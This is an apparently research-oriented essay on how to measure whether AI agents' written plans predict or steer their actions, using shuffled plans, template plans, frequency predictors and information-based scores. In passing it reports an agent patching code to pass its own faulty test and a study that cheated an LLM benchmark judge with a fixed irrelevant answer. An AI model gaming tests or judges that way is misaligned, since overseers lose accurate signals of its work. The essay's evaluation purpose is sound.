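Regrading measures how much a reader can learn about the trace from a plan. It happens after the agent has finished, so the borrowed plan has no effect on the agent's actions. To measure how much the plan's text changes what the agent does, a researcher could instead include the borrowed plan in the agent's instructions at the start, such as giving it the plan for task 3 while it works on task 1.

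In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave agents pairs of plans that differed only in which of two records to look up first. On retail customer-service tasks, the model gpt-5.6-luna looked up record A first in 90.9% of runs with the A-first plan, 0.3% with the B-first plan, and 84.9% with no plan. The A-first plan therefore predicted the action well but barely changed it.

A grader who compared the B-first plan with the runs made under the A-first plan would have found a match less than one time in ten. But when the researchers gave the model the B-first plan, it followed it more than nine times in ten. Poor agreement after a shuffle is therefore not evidence that the agent would ignore the shuffled plan if given it.

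*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that moved reasoning, rather than plans, between decisions. The agent navigated a small text grid, reasoning before each move. The researchers inserted the beginning of its reasoning from one decision into another, then forced the model to choose a move. The choices followed the inserted reasoning. Text that an agent reads as its own can evidently redirect it, which is one reason a plan and a trace may agree.

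An experiment of this kind needs a condition with a plan from another task as well as one with no plan, because removing a plan changes more than its content. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, asked a Llama model for a plan early in a household task. They then compared the model's internal state before each action with its state when they replayed the same history without the plan. On a measure where 0 means no difference, the gap was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second.

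The two histories also differed in length, the position of every later word, and the structure of the conversation, any of which could have contributed to the gap. Mehta and Datta list shuffled plans and filler text of the same length among the controls still needed to isolate the effect of the plan's content. A shuffled plan would keep the request for a plan and the usual form of the reply, and change only the reply's content.

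Filler is a weaker control than a shuffled plan, because an agent can tell that it's irrelevant. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) reports a test in which agents received written guidance on data science, equally long guidance about office supplies, or no guidance. They passed 67.5% of tasks with the data science guidance, 66.9% with the office-supply guidance and 68.3% with none. The 95% interval for the difference in pass rates between the two texts ran from −2.2 to +3.4 points, so there was no sign that the relevant content helped.

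Two other experiments used shuffled material and found that content did matter. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), which compared four models on 23 tasks, agents given the real plan succeeded about 7 percentage points more often than agents given a shuffled plan from another task (90% interval about 1 to 13 points). Agents with the shuffled plan did no worse on average than agents with no added plan. This matters because a shuffled plan that misled agents would have made the real plan look better than it was.

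*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes a similar experiment with the notes that agents save for themselves during long tasks. Erasing the notes cut the success rate by 14.1 points, while replacing them with length-matched notes from another task in the same environment cut it by 11.5. The replacement notes recovered only 2.6 points, although misleading details may have cancelled some of the value of their general advice. This design is a good model for shuffling plans because it holds both the family and the length constant.

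These experiments measured task success or a single choice. To extend them to whole plans, a researcher could give an agent the plan for task 3 while it works on task 1, then grade the new trace against both that plan and the agent's original plan for task 1. If the new trace matched the task 3 plan better than traces from the agent's ordinary runs do, that would show that the supplied plan had influenced the agent. If the new trace still matched the original plan, which the agent could no longer see, that would point to the task itself or the agent's habits.

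### The same problem in judging people

Psychologists faced this problem in the 1950s. In a typical study, a judge filled in a questionnaire the way they thought another person would, and researchers treated the number of correct answers as a measure of empathy. Cronbach (1955) showed in *Processes Affecting Scores on "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* that such scores mix several abilities.

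Cronbach split the judge's error into four parts. One is the judge's general tendency to answer high or low on the scale, and another is error about which people answer high or low overall. The other two most closely match the problem with plans. Stereotype accuracy is knowing how people in general answer each item, which is like the prediction that a repair ends with a test, since that could appear in any plan. Differential accuracy is knowing how one person's answers differ from everyone else's, which is like the prediction in plan 3 that the agent would start with the documentation.

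A judge can do well on stereotype accuracy alone. Cronbach pointed out that someone who answers in a typical way is easy to predict, even for a judge who has never met them. As an illustration, he analysed data from eight people who had interviewed one another and predicted each other's answers. Their predictions of the average answer to each item correlated at about 0.7 with the real averages. The correlations for their predictions of how individuals differed were mostly positive but generally low. Cronbach himself said that eight people are too few to generalise from.

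He separated the parts by algebra and did not re-pair anyone, but re-pairing isolates the same information. Take one judge and one questionnaire item. Across the people judged, let the predictions have mean m and variance V, let the true answers have mean M and variance W, and let C be the covariance between predictions and answers. Then

average squared error, correct pairs = (m − M)² + V + W − 2C

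average squared error, random pairs = (m − M)² + V + W

Random pairing removes only the covariance, because no other term depends on who gave which answer. A judge who knows the typical answer but nothing about individuals has a covariance of 0, so the judge does equally well with real or random pairs.

Research on couples has the same difficulty, because spouses can give similar answers when both answer as most people do. *Measuring similarity in couples* (1994), by Kenny and Acitelli, developed a method that removes this effect by subtracting the average answer to each item before comparing the partners, and applied it to 42 married couples. Comparing each wife with another woman's husband, the direct counterpart of a shuffled plan, would serve the same purpose. The correction seems to matter in practice, because a review of the field found that studies with more robust statistics tended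 to report weaker links, according to PsyPost's *Similarity in long-term romantic couples probably matters less than we think*.

Cronbach cited evidence from N. L. Gage that judges predicted a stranger's answers better when they described a typical member of the stranger's group than when they tried to describe the individual. He concluded that guesses about individual differences add error unless they are accurate enough. Similarly, a plan full of specific but unreliable details can have lower agreement with the execution trace than one that lists only the usual steps.

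## Template plans and what the agent does without a plan

A template plan lists only the usual steps for a kind of task. Someone writes it once, and the grader compares it with every trace using the same matching rule as for the real plans. Shuffling requires a collection of the agent's plans, but a template works as a null model even when the agent has written only one or two.

For the repair agent in the running example, an obvious template is search, reproduce, edit, test (S R E T). The table counts matches by position.

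| Task | Trace | Real plan | Real plan's matches | Template's matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S R E T | S R E T | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | S E T T | S E T D | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | D S E T | D S E T | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | S E E T | S R E T | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | | 14 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

The template matches 11 of 16 steps, so the chance level is 0.69. The corrected score is (0.875 − 0.6875) / (1 − 0.6875), or 0.60, compared with 0.76 against shuffled plans. Under the rule that requires only the same order, the template matches 13 of 16 steps and the corrected score drops to 0.33, compared with 0.45 against shuffled plans.

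The template is harder to beat than shuffled plans because each shuffled plan contains details that suit only its own task. Plan 2, which ends with documentation, matched 3 of 12 steps in the other traces. An agent's plans can therefore beat shuffled plans and still lose to a template. For example, if the real pairs had matched on 10 of 16 steps, and the mismatched pairs had scored as before, the corrected score would be 0.28 against shuffled plans and −0.20 against the template.

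The gain over a template comes entirely from the predictions that differ from it. In the example, the real plan and the template name the same action at 11 positions, so they score the same there (10 of 11). At the other five positions, the real plans are right four times and the template once. Under the same-position rule, this relation always holds:

gain over template = share of predictions that differ × (real plans' match rate on them − template's match rate at the same positions)

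Here the numerator of the corrected score is 5/16 × (4/5 − 1/5), or 0.1875. An agent that wrote the same plan, S R E T, for every task would score 0, however closely it followed that plan.

### Choosing a fair template

A researcher can write the template from general knowledge of the job, copy it from the agent's standing instructions, or ask a language model to plan a typical task without showing it a particular one. A template written with more knowledge of the agent's habits is harder to beat, so a positive score against it means more.

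Like any fair null, the template should make as many predictions as the real plans, at the same level of detail. Otherwise its writer could include only the steps most likely to match. For example, if a step can match anywhere in the trace, the one-step template T matches all four traces, so no real plan could score higher.

One template will not suit all agents equally. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, sorted the actions in 143,209 coding runs into shared types. They profiled 111 agents, each a particular combination of model, software and settings, using eight numbers such as the share of actions spent reading files. They then matched each agent's profile from one half of the code repositories to the most similar profile from the other half. The two profiles belonged to the same agent 85.1% of the time, compared with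 0.9% for a random guess. Some agents may have had different mixes of tasks, which would make them easier to tell apart.

How well a template predicts a run can depend on the agent's settings. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.8 from its lowest to its highest tested level, the share of runs in which it inspected its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. A template that ended with "review the changes" would be a poor guess at the lowest level and a good one at the highest. Trace length, which strongly affects the chance level under the anywhere rule, also varied between models. On the same 110 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8 actions and Claude Opus 5 averaged 47.6.

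The writer must also choose the template before seeing the traces. Of the 625 possible four-letter templates in the example, only S E E T does better than S R E T, matching 12 of 16 steps and lowering the corrected score to 0.50. But someone who found S E E T by trying all 625 on these four traces has fitted it to them, and it might do worse on four new tasks.

Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, calculated how much such a search helps. They studied the practice of trying many prompts on a small test and reporting the best result. If F(k) is the probability that one random guesser gets at most k answers right, then the best of t independent guessers gets at most k right with probability F(k)^t. On a test of 100 two-choice questions, one guesser averages 0.50 and the best of ten averages 0.575. With 1,000 questions, it takes more than 10,000 guessers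 to reach 0.575. They ran 288 experiments in which they picked the best of up to 200 prompts. The best prompt beat a single random guesser in 255 experiments, but in 56 of those it did not beat the best of as many random guessers as there were prompts.

Searching over templates inflates the score even more, because a template repeats its guesses on every task. In the example, a final T matches all four traces, while a final D matches none. On average, one random template scores 0.20, the best of ten scores 0.46, and the best of 100 scores 0.63. If ten guessers instead drew a fresh letter for every step of every task, the best would average only 0.36.

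A grader who wants a strong template can choose it on one set of tasks and use it as the null on another. A template chosen from many because it scored best on the traces being graded is a fair null only if the real plans had a similar advantage, for instance because the researcher tried ten ways of asking for plans and kept the highest-scoring one.

Under the same-position rule, the best template is the most common action at each position, so finding it needs no search. Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues (2023) proved a related result for yes-or-no classification in *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification*. They showed that the Dutch Draw is the best of all methods that ignore the input, provided that the examples come in random order and the measure doesn't depend on that order.

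If a language model judges the matches, a fixed plan can also reveal that the judge is too lenient. In an extreme case, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, gave the same irrelevant response to every instruction in AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of language models, and achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5%. Unlike an ordinary template, their response was meant to cheat the test, but a template with a surprisingly high score is still a good reason to check the judge.

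### Taking the plan away

Many coding agents' instructions include a standard repair plan, which is a ready-made template. Liu and colleagues tested how much of this plan agents would carry out unprompted, using four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) and eight settings.

| Setting | Plan in the instructions |
|---|---|
| Standard | navigate, reproduce, patch, validate |
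| No plan | none |
| No reproduction | navigate, patch, validate |
| No validation | navigate, reproduce, patch |
| Existing tests added | run existing tests, then the standard plan, then run existing tests again |
| Summary added | the standard plan, then summarise the changes |
| Reordered | navigate, patch, reproduce, validate |
| Reminders | the standard plan, repeated every five steps |

In the no-plan setting, the agent received a description of the fault and a general request to change the code accordingly. The models differed in how much of the standard workflow they followed. Devstral-small mostly followed all of it, with some additions, while GPT-5 mini followed part of it, often without reproducing the fault. Both DeepSeek models mostly just navigated and patched.

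These runs could have supplied a chance level for the standard plan, but Liu and colleagues published no table of compliance scores for them. They set no expected sequence for the no-plan setting and described it with flow diagrams and success rates. The typical patterns still allow a rough estimate. On the study's overall compliance measure, a run that only navigates and patches would score 0.63 against the standard plan, and a run with all four phases in order plus one unplanned phase would score 0.93.

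With the plan repeated every five steps, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.85 for plan compliance on the faults it repaired, and Devstral-small scored 0.92. If the typical no-plan run sets the chance level, the corrected scores are about 0.6 for DeepSeek-V3 and about 0 for Devstral-small. These figures are only illustrations, because not every run followed the typical pattern, but they suggest there is less evidence that the plan changed Devstral-small's behaviour, even though its compliance was higher.

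Compliance is also a poor measure of how much a plan helps. All four models repaired fewer faults without the plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which already worked in a similar way without it, and largest for DeepSeek-R1, which had complied least when given the plan. Each model also repaired some faults, between 11 and 34, only when it had no plan. Much of this was luck, but 4 to 16 of these faults per model remained when the researchers counted only faults with consistent results. In those cases, the agent had often written a faulty reproduction test under the standard plan and then kept patching the code to pass it.

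### Changing the plan

The altered plans are more revealing because some of them conflict with what the agent would do without a plan. When the plan omitted only reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still tended to reproduce the fault, but less consistently than when they had no plan, so the shorter plan did influence them. A grader who compared each run only with its plan would have missed this influence and seen only that the agents tended to add a phase the plan had left out.

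Devstral-small also kept reproducing first under the reordered plan, but its order compliance of 0.75 on the faults it repaired is not enough to show this. If the usual labels applied, an agent that obeyed the reordered plan would also score 0.75, because its new tests would count as validation and it would appear to skip reproduction. Devstral-small's phase compliance of 0.99 on repaired faults shows that it did reproduce them, which under these labels means before patching.

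DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, often went straight from navigating to patching, as the reordered plan required. But it did the same with no plan, so this is hardly evidence that it followed the new order.

When Liu and colleagues added a step to the plan for running existing tests, Devstral-small's phase compliance was about 0.95. This is also weak evidence that the model followed the plan, because it already ran existing tests without being told to. When it ran them is more informative, because the plan put these tests first. Devstral-small usually ran them only after navigating, while GPT-5 mini consistently ran them first.

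Default behaviour also depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repairs, the agents gave up on reproduction tests early and checked their patches with existing tests instead of writing new ones. A chance level from one set of tasks may therefore not apply to another.

### Predictions that depart from the default

The less often an agent takes a step by default, the more informative it is when a plan correctly predicts that step. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, told a coding agent to start every function it wrote or changed with the comment "@tracked". In runs without this instruction, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions. The chance level was therefore 0, which made the corrected score equal to raw agreement, and McMillan could attribute any use of the comment to the instruction.

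Most useful steps are more common than that, so a researcher can compare how often they occur with and without the instruction. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) examined files that give coding agents advice about a project. Agents test and read code even without such advice, but with it they ran more tests and searched and read more files.

In tests of single answers, a correct answer doesn't show that a model followed an instruction to answer correctly, because it may have done so out of habit. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave models the same questions under two instructions, one asking for the correct option and the other for an incorrect one. For the questions a model got right under the first instruction, they measured how often it still gave the correct answer under the second. On a school reading test, this failure rate was 95.72% for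 a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 4.15% for one with 27 billion. Larger models usually did better, but on one arithmetic test the 27-billion-parameter model failed more often than the 9-billion-parameter one.

An agent's own plan should be compared with both a template, which represents what the agent usually does on similar tasks, and a no-plan run, which shows what it does on the same task without a plan. Suppose the repair agent also opens the documentation first when it works on task 3 without a plan. The D in plan 3 is then an accurate and unusual prediction, and it predicts the action better than the template does, but the plan didn't cause the action. A plan's predictions must differ from the template and come true to show that the plan contains information about the task, and they must differ from the no-plan run to show that it changes the agent's behaviour.

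### When the plan and the default agree

In *The Default Trap*, Li and colleagues built their experiment around this second comparison. Their 160 tasks came from retail, airline customer service, and AgentDojo, a set of everyday applications such as travel booking and banking. Each task had an A-first and a B-first plan, which differed only in which of two lookups came first. Each pair of plans had two wordings, and for each wording the researchers ran each of two models twice with each plan and once with no plan. This made 3,200 decision windows, short runs that ended when the agent looked something up or stopped for another reason.

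The rates at which gpt-5.6-luna chose A on the retail tasks (90.89% with the A-first plan, 84.90% with no plan and 0.26% with the B-first plan) give three contrasts:

D = (rate of A with the A-first plan) − (rate of A with the B-first plan)

R = (rate of A with the A-first plan) − (rate of A with no plan)

G = (rate of A with no plan) − (rate of A with the B-first plan)

Adding R and G cancels the no-plan rate, so D = R + G. In percentage points, 90.63 = 5.99 + 84.64. R compares the plan with no plan, and it could not have exceeded 15.10 points because the agent already chose A in 84.90% of runs without a plan. Looking only at R therefore makes it easy to conclude wrongly that the agent pays little attention to plans.

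The corrected score is R divided by its largest possible value, with the no-plan rate as the chance level. The same calculation works for B. The table applies it to Li and colleagues' published rates.

| Tasks and model | A with no plan | Corrected score, A-first plan | Corrected score, B-first plan | D, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, gpt-5.6-luna | 84.9% | 0.40 | 0.94 | 90.6 |
| Retail, gpt-5.4-mini | 75.5% | 0.23 | 0.80 | 76.8 |
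| Airline, gpt-5.6-luna | 89.3% | 0.92 | 1.00 | 99.1 |
| Airline, gpt-5.4-mini | 71.4% | 0.84 | 0.92 | 92.9 |
| AgentDojo, gpt-5.6-luna | 66.7% | 0.56 | 0.59 | 67.4 |
| AgentDojo, gpt-5.4-mini | 66.7% | 0.63 | 0.64 | 68.8 |

In the first row, the same model on the same tasks scores 0.40 or 0.94 depending on which record the plan put first. In a single run, seeing gpt-5.6-luna choose B is also much stronger evidence that it had a B-first plan than seeing it choose A is that it had an A-first plan. The model is about 36 times as likely to choose B with the B-first plan as with no plan, but only 1.07 times as likely to choose A with the A-first plan.

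The default can depend on the order of a list. In a further 2,160 decision windows, Li and colleagues made A the first record in a customer's account and B the last, then showed some agents the list in reverse. This study covered 40 retail and airline tasks and added a third model, gemini-3.8-flash. Without a plan, gpt-5.6-luna chose A on the retail tasks in 96.7% of runs with the original order and in none with the reversed order. Across the six pairings of model and domain, reversing the list lowered the rate of choosing A by 63.3 to 98.3 points. But D stayed between 96.7 and 100 points in both orders, so the agents followed the plans about equally well either way.

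For gpt-5.6-luna on the retail tasks, reversing the list raised R for the A-first plan from 3.3 to 100 points and lowered it for the B-first plan from 100 to 0. A researcher who tested only one plan and one order could have found anything from no effect to a 100-point effect. A corrected score for the A-first plan would also have been fragile with the original order. Each order had 60 no-plan runs, and with the original order the model failed to choose A in only two of them, so the plan's entire possible gain depended on those two runs.

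These results suggest an objection to using default behaviour as the chance level. A plan can fully determine what the agent does and still earn no credit, because the agent would have done the same thing anyway. Two of Li and colleagues' cases show this problem. In one, gpt-5.6-luna had to change one order and cancel another. It began by looking up the order to be changed in both A-first runs and in the no-plan run, and the order to be cancelled in both B-first runs. In the other, the plans began with either hotel ratings or hotel prices, and the agent looked up prices first in all five runs. In each task, the plan that agrees with the default matches every time, so its gain over the default is 0. Yet the agent was following the plan in the first case and apparently ignoring it in the second.

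The objection is correct, but it doesn't make the default a bad baseline. Agreement above the default measures how much a supervisor who already knows the agent's habits can learn from a plan about what the agent will do. A plan that only restates those habits adds nothing, even if the agent is following it. Responsiveness to the plan is a separate quantity, which is how far the agent's actions change when the plan changes. It matters to someone who wants to steer the agent, and measuring it requires a comparison between different plans, such as D.

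A large D doesn't show that the agent used the plan as a whole. In another 3,240 decision windows, Li and colleagues replaced the full plans with only the sentence that named the priority. On the retail and airline tasks, that sentence shifted the choice of A by 86.7 to 100 points. The rest of the plan could also affect the choice, since neutral guidance, which named no priority, raised gpt-5.4-mini's rate of A on the airline tasks by 26.7 points compared with no plan (95% interval 8.3 to 46.7). To isolate the effect of one prediction, a researcher would therefore need to keep the rest of the plan and remove or change only that step.

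The researchers supplied all of these plans. An agent that writes its own plan will probably list its default steps most of the time, so its plans would rarely differ the way the A-first and B-first plans do. To measure responsiveness, a researcher would have to edit a step in the agent's plan and rerun the task with the edited plan.

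## Predictors built from action frequencies

Whoever writes a template has to guess what the agent usually does. A frequency predictor replaces that guess with counts from the agent's traces on other tasks. It uses neither the plan nor the task description.

The simplest version names the most common action at every step. If action a occurs n(a) times among N logged actions, its estimated probability is

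p(a) = n(a) / N

A stronger version does this separately for each position. If n_j traces have at least j actions, and n_j(a) of them have action a at position j, then

p(a at position j) = n_j(a) / n_j

The strongest of the three is a first-order Markov model, which predicts each action from the one before it. It divides the number of times b came directly after a by the number of times any action came directly after a:

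p(b after a) = n(a, b) / n(a, any)

The start of the run counts as an extra action, so the model can also predict the first step.

All three should name the most likely action every time, because drawing actions at random in proportion to their frequency gives a weaker null model. In *IdeaTrail*, Guo (2026) published 1,170 synthetic agent runs on developing research ideas. Of the 122,154 tool calls, 51.2% viewed a document, 26.8% searched the web, 9.8% fetched a web page, and four other tools accounted for nearly all the rest. A predictor that always named the viewing tool would be right 51% of the time, while one that drew tools at random in these proportions would be right only 35%.

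The table shows how the predictors do on the repair agent's four traces, with steps matched by position. The agent's own plans matched 14 of 16 steps.

| Predictor | Matches, fitted on all four traces | Matches, each task left out in turn | Corrected score of the plans, tasks left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common action overall | 5 | 4 | 0.83 |
| Most common action at each position | 12 | 10.67 | 0.625 |
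| Markov, whole sequence written in advance | 10 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Markov, sees the trace so far | 13 | 12 | 0.50 |

If a step can match anywhere in the trace, the predictor should count how many traces contain each action instead of how often the action occurs overall. Tests make up only 5 of the 16 actions in the example, but every trace contains one.

### Leaving out the task being predicted

The most common actions at the four positions are S E E T, the template that matched 12 of 16 steps and lowered the corrected score to 0.50. It matched so many steps partly because of overfitting, since it was built from the same traces it was then used to predict.

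Leave-one-out fitting keeps a trace's own actions out of the counts used to predict it. With four traces, the grader predicts trace 1 from the action counts in traces 2 to 4, then repeats this for each of the other three. When several actions tie for most common, each gets an equal share of the prediction.

| Position | Actions in traces 1 to 4 | Matches, fitted on all four | Matches, each left out |
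|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S, S, D, S | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | R, E, S, E | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | E, T, E, E | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | T, T, T, T | 4 | 4 |

The whole difference comes from the second position. E is the most common action there only because traces 2 and 4 both have it. With trace 2 hidden, the other traces have R, S and E, a three-way tie, so the predictor gets a third of a match. Hiding trace 4 gives the same result. The total falls to 10.67 matches out of 16, or two thirds, and the corrected score rises to (0.875 − 0.667) / (1 − 0.667), or 0.625.

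Overfitting makes the null look too strong and the plans too weak. The effect can be large when there are few traces. If an agent picked evenly at random among five actions, no predictor could be right more than 20% of the time on new traces. But if the counts came from four traces, the most common action at each position would match 49% of the actions in those same traces on average. With 100 traces, it would match about 25%.

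Leave-one-out fitting also has a weakness in small samples. Suppose two of the four traces had R at some position and the other two had E. Hiding a trace with R leaves E in the majority, and vice versa, so the predictor would be wrong all four times. This hardly matters with hundreds of traces, but with only a handful it is safer to fit the predictor on a separate set of tasks.

The grader should also hide every run of the task, not just the one being scored, because another run of the same task can reveal the answer. Near-duplicate tasks can reveal it too.

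### When the predictor can see the run

The Markov model does best when it is given the trace so far. It matches 12 of 16 actions with tasks left out, using the position counts when it has no record of what follows an action. But this comparison is unfair to the plans. Before predicting the second action in trace 3, the model is given the first, in which the agent opened the documentation, whereas the plan had to predict both.

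One remedy is to make the model write its whole sequence before the run. It starts with S, adds the most likely action after S, and continues from its own predictions. The result is S E T T, which matches 10 of 16. This is slightly worse than the position predictor, because a chain of the most likely next steps may not contain the most likely action at each position. T usually follows E, but most traces don't reach E until the third position.

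Alternatively, the grader can give the agent the same advantage by asking it before each step what it will do next. The grader can then fairly compare those answers with predictions from a model that sees the trace, but the answers measure short-range prediction and provide little evidence about the original plan.

A supervisor who is already watching the run may want to know what the plan adds. The right null for this is the model that sees the trace. In the example, it misses four actions: the R in trace 1, the D and S that open trace 3, and the repeated edit in trace 4, where it first predicts T. The plans got all four right but missed two actions that the model got right, so they have two more correct predictions overall.

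Research on making agents faster gives some idea of how much seeing the run helps prediction. An agent often waits for its tools, so several systems guess its next call and start it early. *AOSpec* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,921 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Guesses matched the next action 20.9% of the time, all of the next three actions 2.4% of the time, and all of the next five 1.2% of the time.

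The rates fall partly because every step must match. If each guess had succeeded independently, they would have fallen further, to 0.9% for three steps and 0.04% for five. The predictable actions therefore probably cluster in routine stretches. A plan can look accurate over such a stretch without containing anything specific to the task.

### How predictable agent traces are

*AutoTool* (Jia and Li, 2026) reports the most direct measurements, from 322 recorded runs in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. The runs contained 6,014 tool calls. The agent looked around 88.7% of the time after moving to a new place (the action "go_to") and 55.7% of the time after focusing on an object and then waiting.

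Jia and Li summarised the whole set with entropy, the average uncertainty about the next action in bits:

H = −sum over actions of p(a) × log2 p(a)

Entropy is 0 when the next action is certain and reaches its maximum, log2 k bits, when all k actions are equally likely. The size of the significance test for ScienceWorld implies 20 action types, which gives a maximum of 4.32 bits.

| What the predictor knows | Entropy | Highest possible hit rate |
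|---|---|---|
| Overall frequencies | 3.50 bits | about 40% |
| The previous action | 2.52 bits | about 63% |
| The previous two actions | 1.93 bits | about 74% |

The last column uses Fano's inequality to give an upper limit on how often any predictor can be right at a given entropy, but the real hit rate could be much lower. At 2.52 bits of entropy, always predicting the most likely action could be right anywhere from 17% to 63% of the time, so a grader should measure the hit rate directly.

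Overfitting also explains much of the drop from 2.52 to 1.93 bits. Twenty action types make 400 possible pairs of preceding actions, and the model has to estimate 20 probabilities for each pair from only 6,014 calls. When a model is scored on the same calls used to fit it, each extra parameter reduces the measured bits by about 1/(2N ln 2), where N is the number of calls, even if the parameter is useless. The 3,914 extra parameters allowed for in Jia and Li's test would account for about 0.47 of the 0.59 bits, though this approximation is rough when most pairs are rare. By the same calculation, overfitting accounts for only 0.04 of the 0.98 bits gained by the first-order model, so the previous action does influence the next one.

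Jia and Li found a similar pattern in 15,980 runs from ToolBench, a collection of tasks with real web services. Knowing the previous tool left 3.62 bits of uncertainty about the next one, compared with a maximum of 10.64 bits for 1,595 equally common tools. They describe this as a 66% reduction. Some of that reduction reflects that agents use certain tools more than others, and Jia and Li don't report the entropy of overall tool frequencies, which would separate this effect from the effect of knowing the previous tool. They also removed immediate repetitions of a tool, which are often the easiest actions to predict.

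Habits this strong can replace some of an agent's decisions. Jia and Li's AutoTool chooses some actions without calling the language model, using past action sequences and a check against the agent's latest reasoning. On ScienceWorld it chose 690 of 2,316 actions this way, close to the 30% limit they had set. The agent's average task progress barely changed, from 0.716 to 0.708.

Action frequencies can lead to mistakes because they don't capture the details of a particular task. In one household task, the agent walked to a sink and AutoTool tried to open it, because agents that walk to a container usually open it next. A plan for that task could easily have avoided the error.

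*Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (2026) also uses repeated sequences. Its system finds them in past traces and lets a small model carry them out ahead of the main model. On a set of telecom customer-service tasks, this cut running time by 18.59% with no loss in task performance.

Actions are much harder to predict when their details have to match. In *Speculate While You Reason*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict an agent's next tool call and counted a prediction as correct only if the tool and all its arguments were right. The models read the whole run so far, so they had far more information than a frequency table.

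| Predictor of Qwen3-4B's next call | Multi-step questions (MuSiQue) | Airline customer service (τ-bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.3% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-4B itself | 25.3% | 37.2% |

On the questions, the agent writes its own search queries, and free text is hard to match exactly. Across five sets of tasks, Qwen3-4B's average hit rate for its own calls was 29.1% before training, 44.1% after fine-tuning on examples and 61.2% after reinforcement learning. Predicting only the tool's name is easier. *SPORK* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B, when forced to name a tool before reasoning, could often name the one it went on to use.

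A grader therefore can't apply a chance level measured on broad action types to plans that name files or queries.

### Frequency baselines in story prediction

Researchers who study stories learned how strong these baselines can be. In 2008, Nathanael Chambers and Dan Jurafsky introduced the narrative cloze test to measure whether a program had learned scripts, the usual sequences of events in familiar situations. The test removes one event from a chain involving a single character, and the program ranks candidates for the gap. If the police arrest Jon, and he escapes and flees the country, the program might have to recover "fled" from "arrested" and "escaped".

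Their program scored candidates by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two events occur together than their separate frequencies would predict. In 2012, Jans and colleagues tried a model based on the probability of one event following another, much like the Markov model above. The new model beat the original method under many conditions, according to *Learning to predict script events from domain specific text*.

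*Statistical Script Learning with Multi-Argument Events* (Pichotta and Mooney, 2014) was the first paper to compare these systems with a plain list of the most common events, using 10,000 missing events from newspaper articles. The list was the same for every story, and its top ten events included the right one 29.7% of the time. The system of Jans and colleagues scored 28.2% on the same measure. Pichotta and Mooney's own system, which also tracked how several characters interacted, scored 33.6%, so it learned something beyond the frequencies.

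The original method did much worse when Rudinger, Rastogi and colleagues (2015), in *Script Induction as Language Modeling*, ran 17,836 such tests. It ranked the right event in its top ten in 11.6% of them, compared with 29.5% for the frequency list, 29.8% for the model of Jans and colleagues, and 36.6% for a general-purpose language model. Rudinger and colleagues concluded that either language models were better at learning scripts or the test was unsuitable for measuring script knowledge.

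In *Behind the Scenes of an Evolving Event Cloze Test*, Chambers (2017) attributed the high scores of frequency-based predictors to changes in the test. People had chosen the original event chains by hand and left out repeated events. Later researchers extracted chains automatically and kept the repetitions, and forms of "said" came to make up 20% of the data. In one chain of ten events, five were "said", so a program that always guessed "said" would be right half the time. With the repetitions removed, it would be right one time in six.

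A single setting could also reverse the ranking. In Chambers's version of the test, which counted the top 50 predictions, the original method found 3.8% of the missing events and the frequency list found 33.8%. When Chambers excluded rare events from the original method's predictions, its score rose to 39.1%. It had scored lower mostly because it ranked rare events above common ones, and most of the events in the test were common.

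*Causal Inference of Script Knowledge* (2020) dropped every case in which the answer was one of the most frequent events, and the language model's score fell steeply.

Graders of plans can run the same check by scoring the plans again without the most routine steps. They should use other traces to decide which steps to exclude, and do so before seeing the results. In the repair example, every trace has a test in the fourth position. Leaving that position out raises the corrected score against the position predictor from 0.625 to 0.81. Some of that rise is undeserved, because the exclusion also removes plan 2's wrong prediction that the agent would finish with documentation.

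### Scoring predictions by information

Instead of excluding common steps, the grader can give them less weight. If a step comes true at base rate q without any help from the plan, a match on it is worth

log2(1/q) bits

A match on a step with a base rate of 0.05 is worth 4.3 bits, about 28 times as much as the 0.15 bits for a match on a step with a base rate of 0.9.

If there is no penalty for misses, however, this rule rewards uninformed guesses. A plan with no information about the task would still match the rare step 5% of the time and earn 0.22 bits per prediction on average. Rarity alone deserves no credit, as Chambers's figures show. The original story method predicted events with an average information content of 9.4, compared with 5.8 for the frequency list, but nearly all of the story method's predictions were wrong.

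To penalise misses, the grader needs to know how confident a prediction is. Let r be the probability that it will come true, given that the plan contains it. The score is then

match: log2(r / q)

miss: log2((1 − r) / (1 − q))

Suppose the agent's predictions of a step with base rate 0.05 come true 60% of the time. A match scores 3.6 bits and a miss scores −1.2, for an average gain of about 1.7 bits per prediction. If the predictions came true no more often than the base rate, the same scores would produce an average loss of about 1 bit. For a step with base rate 0.9 that occurs 95% of the time when predicted, a match scores only 0.08 bits and a miss scores −1.

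A correct prediction scores the full 0.15 or 4.3 bits only when r is 1, meaning that the plan is certain. A single miss would then lower the score by infinitely many bits. Plans rarely state probabilities, so the grader has to estimate r from how often similar predictions came true on other tasks.

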